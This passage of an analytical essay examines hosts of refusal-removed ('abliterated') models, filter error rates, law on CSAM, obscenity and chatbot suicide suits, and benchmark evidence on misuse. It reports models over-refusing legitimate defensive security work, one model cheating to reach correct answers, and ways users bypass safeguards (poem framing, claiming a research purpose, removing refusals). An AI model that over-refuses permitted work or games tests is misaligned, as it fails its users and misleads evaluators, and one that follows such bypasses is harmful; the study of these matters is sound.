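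A low threshold can produce a surprising number of wrong blocks, because most requests are harmless. Let $b$ be the share of requests that are forbidden, $s$ the share of forbidden requests that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked requests that really are forbidden is then

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When forbidden requests are rare, even a filter that sounds accurate can block mostly harmless ones. For example, a service might receive a million requests, of which 1,000 are forbidden. If its filter catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it stops 950 forbidden requests, lets 50 through, and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the blocked requests are forbidden.

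Real rates vary between categories and services, but this is a good reason to treat a block as weak evidence about the user. A host that closed accounts after one block would mostly close those of innocent people. Several blocks on closely related requests would be stronger evidence, though a security tester or a crime novelist could also trigger several.

Alarming vocabulary often triggers wrong blocks, as it does over-refusals, so they mostly affect people whose work deals with violence, abuse or hacking. Filters more often miss harmful content when the harm depends on something outside the text. A letter demanding payment of an invoice reads the same whether or not the debt exists, so a filter can catch an obvious scam and miss a well-written one. Users can also disguise a request. According to WXXI News, writing it as a poem is one way users have got chatbots to answer questions they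 had initially refused.

Combining checks can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. If a host blocks a request when either of two filters flags it, the host will miss fewer prohibited requests but block more permitted ones. Requiring both filters to flag the request has the opposite effect. Sending uncertain cases to a person may reduce both kinds of error, but it takes time and requires somebody at the host or the customer to read the text.

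### A survivor's memoir

Suppose an adult who was sexually abused as a child is writing a memoir and asks a model to help edit the chapter about the abuse. The chapter describes what happened, how the adults around the child failed to notice, and how the abuse affected the writer's later life. It is not written to arouse anyone. Few people would want a service to treat it as abuse material, but policies differ on what counts as such material.

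OpenAI bans uses that "cause, enable, facilitate, support, or encourage" the abuse or sexualisation of anyone under 18. Those verbs concern a text's purpose or effect, and an honest account of abuse has none of these purposes. Anthropic prohibits sexualising minors even in fiction, but a memoir that treats the abuse as abuse can stay within that rule.

The more briefly worded policies are more likely to block the author's chapter. Google prohibits content that "relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation", which, read literally, includes a survivor's memoir, a court report and a leaflet for parents. Google says it may make exceptions for documentary or artistic work, and the author would depend on one. Together AI's phrase, content involving minors "in a sexual context", could also include the chapter. Abliteration.ai reportedly limits text that describes CSAM. Depending on how it interprets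 that limit, it might refuse to help with the chapter but still answer the sort of question about a pathogen that TechCrunch asked.

A company is unlikely to apply its policy this literally, but its filter still has to decide whether to block a particular text, and it can't confirm that the author is a survivor. Allowing every request described as a memoir would let anyone get abuse material by using that description, while disregarding the description may block survivors.

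Some sentences in the chapter probably fall within the category and others outside it. A model could help with the order of events, the dialogue with a teacher who suspected something, and the years afterwards, while declining to add sexual detail. A good human editor might make much the same distinction. OpenAI's safe-completion training aims for this kind of partial help, which a filter that can only allow or block the whole answer can't provide. A host that replaces trained refusals with such a filter may therefore handle this chapter worse than the original model would have, although it handles many other sensitive requests more freely.

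A charity writing a leaflet to warn parents about grooming has to explain how abusers win a child's trust and persuade the child to keep secrets. Anthropic's policy prohibits facilitating grooming and giving instructions for concealing abuse. The leaflet would contain some of the same facts as prohibited material, but would present them as warning signs, followed by what a parent should do. It wouldn't need messages for an adult to send to a child. If the charity asked for realistic examples of such messages, the answer would be much closer to something an abuser could use, despite the charity's purpose.

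The same distinction applies to a school leaflet about self-harm. The leaflet can tell teachers what to look for and how to respond without listing methods, and Anthropic's ban specifically mentions requests for methods and for ways to hide self-harm. A filter that blocks the whole topic would block the leaflet. A filter that blocks only practical instructions would probably allow it, but might miss a student in distress who asks a vague question.

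A moderation dataset is harder still to build because it has to contain the bad material. A social network training a classifier to detect threats needs many examples of threats. Klyman notes that models with usage restrictions will generally classify toxic text but won't write it. Abliteration.ai sells a service that will. On its page *AI for trust and safety teams training toxic content classifiers*, the company argues that these teams shouldn't have to work through the filters they are trying to improve.

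This is a reasonable complaint about threats and insults. A moderation team may need thousands of varied examples, and one more insult adds little to what is already online. But a threat generated for moderation work is still a threat if somebody copies it out of the dataset and sends it. A host could limit this risk by checking who the customer is or how they will store the dataset, but a content filter can't do either.

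The stricter policies make no exception for a moderation team that wants CSAM to train a classifier. OpenAI's ban applies whether or not AI generated any part of the material, and Anthropic's explicitly includes AI-generated CSAM. A team could ask a model to help write the classifier's labelling rules or analyse its mistakes, but not to generate new examples of the material.

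## The legal, contractual and moral grounds for the remaining limits

Abliteration.ai publicly names two limits, on text describing CSAM and text describing self-harm. A company might set such limits because the content is illegal, because it fears lawsuits, because a supplier requires them, or because it thinks producing the content is wrong. Each reason would lead to a somewhat different list of limits.

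### Images and text in American criminal law

US federal law defines child pornography, its older term for CSAM, as a visual depiction, so a written story falls outside the definition, however explicit. The definition covers photographs of real children, computer-generated images that look just like them, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual act.

Text can still be illegal if it is obscene. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Obscenity* sets out the test, which comes mainly from the 1973 Supreme Court case *Miller v. California*. By community standards, the work as a whole must appeal to a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex and show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way. It must also lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A survivor's memoir would almost certainly have such value and so would not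 be obscene. Selling obscene material online carries up to five years in prison.

Prosecutors have used obscenity law against written stories. Thomas Arthur ran a website with more than 25,000 erotic stories, many of them about the rape and abuse of children, and charged for full access. A jury convicted him on nine counts, five of them for stories that other people had written. On appeal, Judge Higginson (2022) accepted in *United States of America versus Thomas Alan Arthur* that none of the charged material was child pornography, but upheld the convictions for the stories because they were obscene. The court found that the stories had almost no plot and no serious value, and rejected Arthur's comparison of them to *Lolita* and *The Color Purple*. It reversed one conviction, for a simple drawing that it did not consider patently offensive. Arthur's 40-year sentence had included 20 years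 for that drawing and 20 for four of the stories.

A company whose model writes such a story on request is in a different position from Arthur, who uploaded the stories himself. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew what it was supplying, which would be difficult if no employee had read the text. A company that advertised such stories, or kept supplying them after finding out that customers were buying them, would be in a position much closer to his.

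The U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* prohibits producing, distributing or possessing obscene pictures of minors. The ban covers drawings and computer-generated images, even if the child doesn't exist. In August 2026 a federal appeals court limited the ban on possession in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (available from Law.co). Anderegg, a software engineer, was accused of using the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children who didn't exist, and of sending some to a minor.

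The appeals court followed two Supreme Court decisions, from 1969 and 2002. The 1969 decision protects the private possession of obscene material at home. In 1990 the Supreme Court made an exception for abuse images of real children, because possession supports a market that depends on abusing them, but in 2002 it refused to extend that reasoning to images made without any child. The government argued that AI images could be used to groom children, could make abuse seem normal, and could make real abuse images harder to identify and prosecute. The appeals court replied that the Supreme Court had already rejected each of these arguments, and upheld a lower court's dismissal of the possession charge. Two of the three judges added that they would welcome new guidance, since image generators now produce far more realistic images.

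The charges of producing and distributing the images, and of sending them to a minor, remain. The right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to buy it or receive it from others. A host that sends an obscene image to a customer may therefore be committing a crime even if the customer can lawfully keep it.

### The duty to report

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires an online service with actual knowledge of apparent child pornography to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. A service that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $600,000 for a first failure if it has fewer than 100 million monthly users, and up to $850,000 if it is larger. The statute does not require services to monitor customers or scan for such material.

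Neither the offence in Anderegg's case nor the obscenity offences that apply to stories trigger the duty to report, so a host doesn't have to report a customer who requests a story about an invented child. But sex trafficking of minors and enticing a minor into sexual activity do trigger it. If a customer asked for help persuading a particular child to meet, and the host learned of the request, it might have to report the customer even though the exchange was only text.

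A service that makes a report must preserve the reported material for a year, even if it has promised zero retention. A host that stores no text and whose staff read none will seldom learn of anything to report. Abliteration.ai's data policy mentions images, so customers can apparently upload them, and an uploaded photograph could be CSAM in the full legal sense. A filter that recognised such a photograph might give the company the knowledge that triggers the duty to report.

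### Intimate images of real people

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from real ones. If the person shown is an adult, the publisher must have intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. The Act has exceptions for police work, medical treatment, and legitimate scientific or educational purposes. It covers only images, and it criminalises publishing them or threatening to, not generating them, so a host that sells only text is largely unaffected.

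Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* explains that this duty applies mainly to forums for users' content, but also to services that routinely publish or make available intimate images without consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also applied it to makers of AI tools. It sent warning letters to 12 companies whose software "undresses" people in photographs, and its template for the letters treats each company as a covered platform.

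Minnesota went further and banned the technology itself. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued in July 2026 to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, condemns such apps and Grok's part in spreading sexualised pictures, but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. Laws against publishing an image are easier to defend because they apply to a particular act with a particular victim, while a ban on a tool also affects people who use it for other purposes.

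### British and European law

Whether a real child was involved matters less in British law than in American law. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs, and a 2009 law bans possession of some obviously drawn or animated images of child abuse, even at home. Since 2015 it has also been an offence to possess a written guide to sexually abusing children, so a British user could commit a crime by saving a model's answer that contains one.

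The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, set out a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce CSAM. It also extended the existing offence covering written guides to include advice on making such images with AI. The new offence targets tools built for one illegal purpose, so it would be hard to apply to a general language model whose refusals someone has removed.

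The European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise realistic images of children in sexual acts, which can include AI-made images. A member state may exempt images that a person makes and keeps for private use if no real child was involved and there is no risk of the images spreading. This exemption has a similar effect to the Anderegg decision, but it is the legislators' choice rather than a constitutional right. In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement directive that would explicitly mention artificial images and cover written instructions for abuse.

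### Weapons, malware and intent

The law on weapons and malware usually depends on what someone intends or knows, not just on what a text contains. A 1999 US law makes it a crime to teach someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the particular recipient intends to use it that way. Publishing a chemistry textbook meets neither condition, and hosting software that answers a stranger's question about explosives normally doesn't either. The host's position might change if the customer announced a plan to bomb a building and an employee read the message.

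The main US law on computer crime likewise punishes people who intentionally damage computers, not everyone who writes code capable of damaging them. The UK's Computer Misuse Act is somewhat stricter, because someone who supplies a hacking tool can be guilty if they believe it is likely to be used in a crime. The UK's Terrorism Act 2000 is stricter still. It makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, and prosecutors don't have to prove a terrorist purpose. That legal risk falls mainly on the user who asks for the information and keeps it.

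Laws that depend on what a host knows, including the duty to report CSAM, fit hosted models badly, because a host can reduce its legal exposure by not looking at what customers request.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Self-harm carries a different legal risk, because the most prominent cases are civil suits by bereaved families. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

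In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that Raine had broken its terms of use. A company can therefore use a written ban in its legal defence even when the ban didn't prevent the conversation.

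Section 230, a 1996 US law, may not protect a company in this position. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, such as a harmful message that a user posts on a forum. But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a provider of it, and no other person wrote the sentences that a chatbot produces. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so would not be protected.

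The best reply is that users supply the request and sometimes most of the words. If a customer pastes in a defamatory letter and asks the model to correct its spelling, the defamation is the customer's. If the customer asks for advice and the model suggests a method of suicide, the company has a much weaker case. In either situation, Section 230 doesn't protect the company from federal criminal charges, including those for obscenity.

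California also regulates "companion chatbots", which are designed to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Since January 2026, a company may offer one only if it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service. It probably would not cover a host that sells programmers access to a model, but it would cover a customer who used that model to build an AI girlfriend. Both might face an ordinary negligence claim if a user died.

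### Licences, clouds and payment companies

A model's licence could require its users to block certain content. Meta's Llama licences incorporate a policy against uses such as developing weapons, exploiting children and encouraging self-harm, so a host that ignored it would risk losing its right to use the model.

Descriptions of GLM-5.3's licence differ, probably because people confuse the model with related ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3's predecessor and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash both use the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the software. Zhipu's Hugging Face page for the full model lists its licence as "other". Noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* reports that this licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word, including the right to modify and sell the model, but adds one condition. A company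 that sells access to models and has, with its affiliates, more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months must pass a Zhipu security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially.

The licence therefore gives a small host no reason to block anything. The condition would apply to Amazon, which has its own strong safeguards, but not to a start-up that removes the model's refusals. It also exempts companies, such as routers, that only relay requests to models hosted elsewhere.

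Cloud providers have more practical power, because they can switch off the machines. Amazon's acceptable use policy for its cloud business prohibits illegal activity, the promotion of violence or terrorism, attacks on computer systems, and content that promotes child sexual exploitation. It has no general ban on adult content, and doesn't obviously prohibit a security consultant from asking how an exploit works.

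Payment companies are stricter about sexual content than about security research. Stripe, which processes Abliteration.ai's payments, restricts businesses that sell pornography, including written pornography. A host that lets customers decide whether to allow adult content may therefore still have to avoid marketing itself as a source of it. In July 2025 Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, removed some adult games because they might break the rules of payment processors and card networks. Most of those games were probably legal, but a shop would lose most of its customers if it couldn't take card payments.

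### How a supplier forced a filter on Civitai

The history of Civitai, a website where people share image models, shows how such pressure can work. In December 2023 Civitai also let users generate images on its site, which a company called OctoML produced on machines rented from Amazon. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, the news site's investigation found that users were trying to make sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent. Leaked messages showed that OctoML's executives already knew some images "could be categorized as child pornography".

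On the day the investigation appeared, Civitai began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual words. It also began automatically altering requests with mature themes so that the model would avoid generating children, and by that evening it had done this for more than 1.4 million images. The celebrity filter stopped requests for nude pictures of Taylor Swift but not of some other celebrities.

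OctoML then added its own, much broader filter, which blocked even the prompt "woman nude". Soon afterwards it ended its contract with Civitai. Civitai told users to complain to OctoML and looked for a supplier with fewer objections. By that Saturday it had announced a likely replacement.

OctoML knew about the images before the investigation but acted only after the public learned of them, which suggests that it cared more about the risk to its reputation than about the content. Its filter blocked a lot of legal material as well as the abuse. A supplier that wants to end a scandal quickly has little reason to separate the two carefully, especially when most of the complaints go to its customer. Civitai quickly began looking for a replacement, which shows that this pressure is limited when other suppliers are willing to take the business. In May 2025, however, Civitai lost its card processor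 over AI-generated sexual content, and payment companies are harder to replace.

### The dual-use argument

A host can also defend a short list of limits on moral grounds. Some content, such as CSAM, has no legitimate use, so blocking it doesn't harm honest users. Information about hacking and biology is dual-use. The same explanation of a security flaw helps both the person repairing it and the person attacking it, and the same facts about a virus help both vaccine researchers and terrorists. A host can't tell these people apart, so it should block only content that has no legitimate use.

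This argument has three premises. The first is that the blocked content has no legitimate use, and the second is that hosts can't tell legitimate users from dangerous ones. The third, which people often leave unstated, is that any legitimate use makes content acceptable, however much damage it could do.

The third premise is the weakest. Let $q$ be the share of requests that come from people who intend harm, $u$ the probability that an answer makes the difference between their succeeding and failing, $D$ the damage if they succeed, and $B$ the benefit of an answer to a legitimate user. Answering does more good than harm on average if

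$$(1-q)\,B > q\,u\,D$$

A host should sometimes refuse one kind of request and answer another that attackers make more often, as two examples with invented numbers show. In the first, one in 100 questions about a common software flaw comes from an attacker, the answer enables an attack that would otherwise have failed one time in 100, and a successful attack costs $50,000. The expected damage is $5 per request, so the host should answer if the answer is worth $20 to an honest programmer. In the second, one in 10,000 questions about making a virus more dangerous comes from someone who means harm, the answer enables an outbreak one time in 10,000, and an outbreak costs $10 billion. The expected damage is $100 per request, so the host should refuse if the answer is worth only $20 to a researcher.

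Nobody knows the real numbers, particularly $u$, but the example shows why cyber and biological requests belong in separate categories. Hacking requests also differ among themselves. Both $u$ and $D$ may be far higher when a model such as GLM-5.3 builds a working exploit than when it explains a published flaw.

The number of legitimate users and the ease of checking them matter too. Many programmers and security workers need to understand attacks, and plenty are volunteers or freelancers with no institution to vouch for them. Far fewer people need to know how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and most of them work in laboratories that a host could contact. If checks reduced the share of dangerous users from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the expected damage in the virus example would fall to $1 per request, and the host could answer verified researchers while refusing everyone else.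 The dual-use argument leaves out this option because it covers only blocking a request for all customers or allowing it for all of them.

The first premise is also false if taken literally. A company that trains a classifier to detect CSAM has a legitimate need for examples of it. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether AI models can produce CSAM, because such testing would otherwise risk breaking the law. It would be more accurate to say that very few people have a legitimate need for such material, and that the authorities can approve them individually. This still justifies banning the material on a general service, because the approved testers can work under separate arrangements.

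The case for banning sexual images of real children is overwhelming, since making them requires abuse and every copy adds to the harm. The case against sexual stories about invented children depends more on indirect effects, for which the evidence is less clear. The judges in Anderegg's case found the research on whether viewing abuse images leads people to commit abuse inconclusive. A host can still reasonably refuse to write such stories, since few customers lose anything of value. Some survivors and novelists do, which is a reason to define the limit narrowly.

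But the revised premise also applies to the most dangerous biological requests. Few people have a legitimate reason to make them, a host could identify most of those who do, and the possible damage is far greater. A host that accepts this reasoning for CSAM should also block detailed help with pathogens on its general service.

A host might object that refusing would achieve little, because terrorists could find the same information elsewhere or download an edited model and run it themselves. This objection is serious because those alternatives lower $u$. But it applies equally to written sexual content about children, which an edited model on a home computer can also produce, and hosts don't treat that as a reason to sell such content.

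### Moral argument or legal exposure

The table compares the moral considerations with the main American legal risk for a host that sells only text. The ratings for legitimate demand and possible damage are rough judgements.

| Content | Legitimate demand | Possible damage | Main US legal risk for a text host | Abliteration.ai's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual text about minors | Very low | Disputed for invented children, severe where it helps someone abuse a real child | Obscenity charges | Blocked, according to the company |
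| Self-harm | High, for prevention, counselling and fiction | Death of the user | Lawsuits by families | Blocked, according to the company |
| Enhancing a pathogen | Low | Possibly thousands of deaths or more | Criminal liability mainly if the host knows of a plan | Left to the customer |
| Software exploits | High | Usually financial, sometimes much worse | Criminal liability mainly if the host intends or knows of an attack | Left to the customer |
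| Adult sexual fiction | High | Low | Obscenity charges in extreme cases | Left to the customer |

The dual-use argument doesn't explain this pattern. The company says it limits text about self-harm, even though such text has many legitimate uses, including the school leaflet for teachers. But TechCrunch obtained advice on pathogens, which has fewer legitimate users and could lead to far more deaths.

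Legal exposure better explains the remaining limits. The company limits the two subjects for which prosecutors or grieving families have already taken someone to court over words alone. It leaves to customers the subjects for which a host faces little legal risk unless it knows what a user is planning. The explanation is imperfect because the obscenity risk from text is small for a host whose staff don't read it. Public disgust at CSAM, the rules of cloud and payment companies, and concern for suicidal users would also lead to much the same list. A company can also have a moral reason, unrelated to dual use, to protect a suicidal customer, because the person at risk is the one asking.

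Some companies set limits for reasons other than fear of liability. Anthropic bans help with biological weapons and runs a filter to block it, although criminal law would rarely apply to a company that merely answered a stranger's question. The ban and the filter make more sense as a judgement about how bad the worst case could be.

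## Evidence on legitimate use and misuse

How strict a host should be depends partly on how much edited models help honest users and how much they help criminals. There are few measurements of either, and most concern unedited models, though both sides of the dispute make confident claims.

### The case for edited models

People who defend edited models usually cite security work first. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, needs to write the same exploits as a criminal. The criminal can edit a model or download an edited one, while a tester at a careful company may have to use an approved model, so refusals slow down the defender but not the attacker. Abliteration.ai's co-founder says the company wants defenders to be able to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media.

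Refusals matter more when an AI agent works alone, because it may stop halfway through the task, whereas a person can reword a question that a model refuses. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), who work for the security company Cracken AI, wanted a model that would help with hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, they say that an edited model can carry out much more of an authorised attack by itself.

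The researchers edited Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, and reduced its refusals of their own cybersecurity requests from 100% to 7%. The edited model still refused every request for explicit content, but refusals of requests to violate someone's privacy fell from 100% to 44%. On a collection of public benchmarks, refusals fell from 88% to 51% for cybercrime and from 100% to 88% for chemical and biological topics. A security company may therefore not need a model that helps with everything, although this edit also reduced refusals outside cybersecurity. The researchers counted refusals and tested general knowledge, but did not report whether the model got better at security work.

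Moderation teams similarly complain about models that refuse to write the examples their classifiers need. Samuel Hunter of the counterterrorism consortium NCITE told NPR, in a report that WXXI News republished, that police might use an edited model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Novelists may want help writing a convincing murderer or torturer. Other people just want a model that doesn't refuse ordinary questions because they resemble dangerous ones.

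Edited models are also useful for research, because when a model refuses a test, researchers can't tell whether it could have passed. *Willing but Unable* (2026) uses abliteration to find out whether coding models that fail to insert a security flaw are refusing or lack the skill. The study compares 1,260 answers from original and edited models of three sizes. Researchers who develop defences against abliteration also need edited models to test their defences on.

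Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops an automated tool for editing models, objects on political grounds to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. He told NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. This argument supports downloadable models better than hosted ones, since a host can also change its rules or close an account.

### Measured benefits for security work

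The best evidence of over-refusal in security work comes from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students to three models during the competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all of them had a legitimate purpose. They refused 43.8% of requests to make systems more secure, 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, and no requests to analyse logs.

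The models refused students' requests more often when the requests mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorisation. They refused 21.8% of these requests, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them.

These rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by matching keywords, including phrases that a good analysis of malware might contain, such as "could be used for". On 200 answers that people also labelled, keyword matching counted 50% as refusals, while the majority of annotators counted only 35%. The models also date from 2024. The only open-weight one, Llama 3.3 70B, refused 6.6% of requests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%. Customers of a closed model can't edit it to remove refusals, so they would have to switch to another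 model, which might be less capable.

Removing refusals doesn't help with every failure. Let $w$ be the probability that a model attempts a task, and $a$ the probability that an attempt succeeds. The unedited model succeeds with probability $wa$. If an edit makes it always try and leaves its skill unchanged, the gain is

$$a - wa = (1-w)\,a$$

Removing refusals from a model yields little gain if the model already attempts nearly every task, or if it seldom succeeds when it tries. *PentestEval* (2025) tested models on separate stages of a penetration test. The models refused 6 of 648 initial requests (0.93%) in the stages that involved writing or revising an exploit, and none in the other stages with reported refusal data. Editing these models to remove refusals could have raised their success rate on the exploit tasks by at most about one percentage point.

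SC Media reports that some security companies value edited models for advanced red-teaming (imitating an attacker to test defences), while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. In a small experiment by Isaac and Gervais, fine-tuning improved security scores far more than ablation did, which supports the second group. Fine-tuning can raise $a$ as well as $w$, but a freelancer may not have suitable examples or the money for training.

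Companies that use an edited model as an agent also need to check how it makes decisions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model on an economic decision task. The originals never refused in 10,800 decisions, so there were no refusals to remove, but the edited versions still decided differently. The edit made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident. A security team might see a similar change when it uses an edited agent to decide which weaknesses are urgent.

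Editing a model to remove refusals measurably helps with security work when the unedited model would refuse the request, but the benefit is small on the tasks that researchers have tested. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for fiction or for moderation datasets.

### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, published the results of a pilot benchmark on 1 July 2026. Its launch statement, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), covers almost 2,500 responses from 27 models. Each response was to a single question based on the ways terrorists might use AI, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal.

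The models refused fully in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they first refused, then gave the content anyway, which the organisation calls hedged compliance. About a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused around 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so open weights did not by themselves make a model rank poorly.

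Two of the 27 models tested were abliterated, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These two and two Mistral models ranked lowest. Including the abliterated models changed the overall results only modestly. If every model answered about the same number of questions, the other 25 fully refused about 61% of theirs, compared with 57% for all 27.

Two models are too few to show how edited models behave in general. The launch statement also omits the unedited versions' compliance rates, which readers would need to work out the effect of editing. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories of models with weakened safeguards. The models it tested complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, according to 10a Labs. Neither result measures how useful the answers were.

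In the result that attracted most attention, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers kept the technical content of a request the same but changed its stated purpose from causing harm to research. Campbell and colleagues found more refusals when students said they had permission, which seems to contradict this result, but the two comparisons have different baselines. The students' other requests mostly gave no purpose, while the 17% in the terrorism test comes from people who said they wanted to hurt someone. Some of the rise may therefore come from leaving out that statement rather than from claiming to be a researcher. The testers also used a version with no stated purpose, which would help separate the two effects, but the launch statement doesn't give its compliance rate.

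Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, because real users can ask follow-up questions and try again. The pilot was also only in English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that the organisation has identified. But the results could also be too high, because the testers were looking for failures and the statement gives no error rate for the grading.

### Ability and willingness in open-weight models

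A model can give an attacker real help only if it is capable of the task and does not refuse it. Government evaluators have measured capability and refusal separately for several Chinese open-weight models, without editing any of them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the requests used publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten tasks that required it to build an exploit but didn't present this as malicious.

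GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so this result measures the models' willingness to answer rather than their ability.

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the organisation's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. CAISI's results show that GLM-5.2 has some trained refusals, but it probably refuses mainly when a request states a malicious purpose, and SaferAI's technical tasks may not have stated one.

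For such tasks $w$ is already 1, so an attacker would gain nothing by editing the model. Removing refusals matters more when the request is plainly harmful however the user words it, or when the attacker wants to discuss the whole plan openly. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on misuse, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The institute matched each open model to the earlier closed model with the most similar score and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, but on a longer simulated attack it got only as far as one released nearly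 seven months earlier. The institute made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It did not study other subjects, such as biology.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

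A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, released in July 2026, with the best American models. In tests on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the American models did so about 20 times on average. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. Its refusal training did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

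The evaluators measured the closed models' full ability by switching off filters that ordinary customers can't remove. An attacker can use an open-weight model's full ability, but safeguards limit what they can do with a closed model. The gap in ability between closed and open-weight models may therefore be smaller for an attacker than the evaluators measured.

In October 2026 the security company Irregular tested the unedited GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the model lacked the ability to complete the other ten. In a separate test, it had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in public code. Code it remembered from training contributed to about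 80% of the successful runs examined, so its score may overstate how well it would do with unfamiliar software.

### Public information and uplift

A common defence of edited models is that the dangerous information is already public. Anyone can look up how explosives work, so a model that repeats the answer changes little. This is a good objection to counting every harmful-looking answer as harm. The better measure is uplift, the difference that the model makes to a person's chance of success:

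$$U = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success with the best alternative})$$

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot compared the models' answers with web search. For each question, the testers used software to run equivalent searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much further the model's answer went. On weapons of mass destruction and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available, and nine gave at least one that was accurate and detailed enough to act on.

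This is evidence against the claim that models only repeat what a search would find. But each model answered about 90 questions, so giving one such answer is a fairly low bar. The testers also compared texts rather than people, and someone with good instructions may still lack the materials or practical skill to follow them. A more direct test would give beginners a harmless task of similar difficulty, let half of them use a model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how many in each group succeeded.

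Comparing an edited model with web search also overstates the effect of the edit. Suppose 2% of would-be attackers succeed using a search engine, 3% using an ordinary model, and 4% using an edited one. The edited model's uplift over search is two percentage points, but the edit accounts for only one of them. In the terrorism pilot, the two edited models produced only about 7% of the responses. Even if all of those gave usable help, most of the help came from models with their trained refusals intact.

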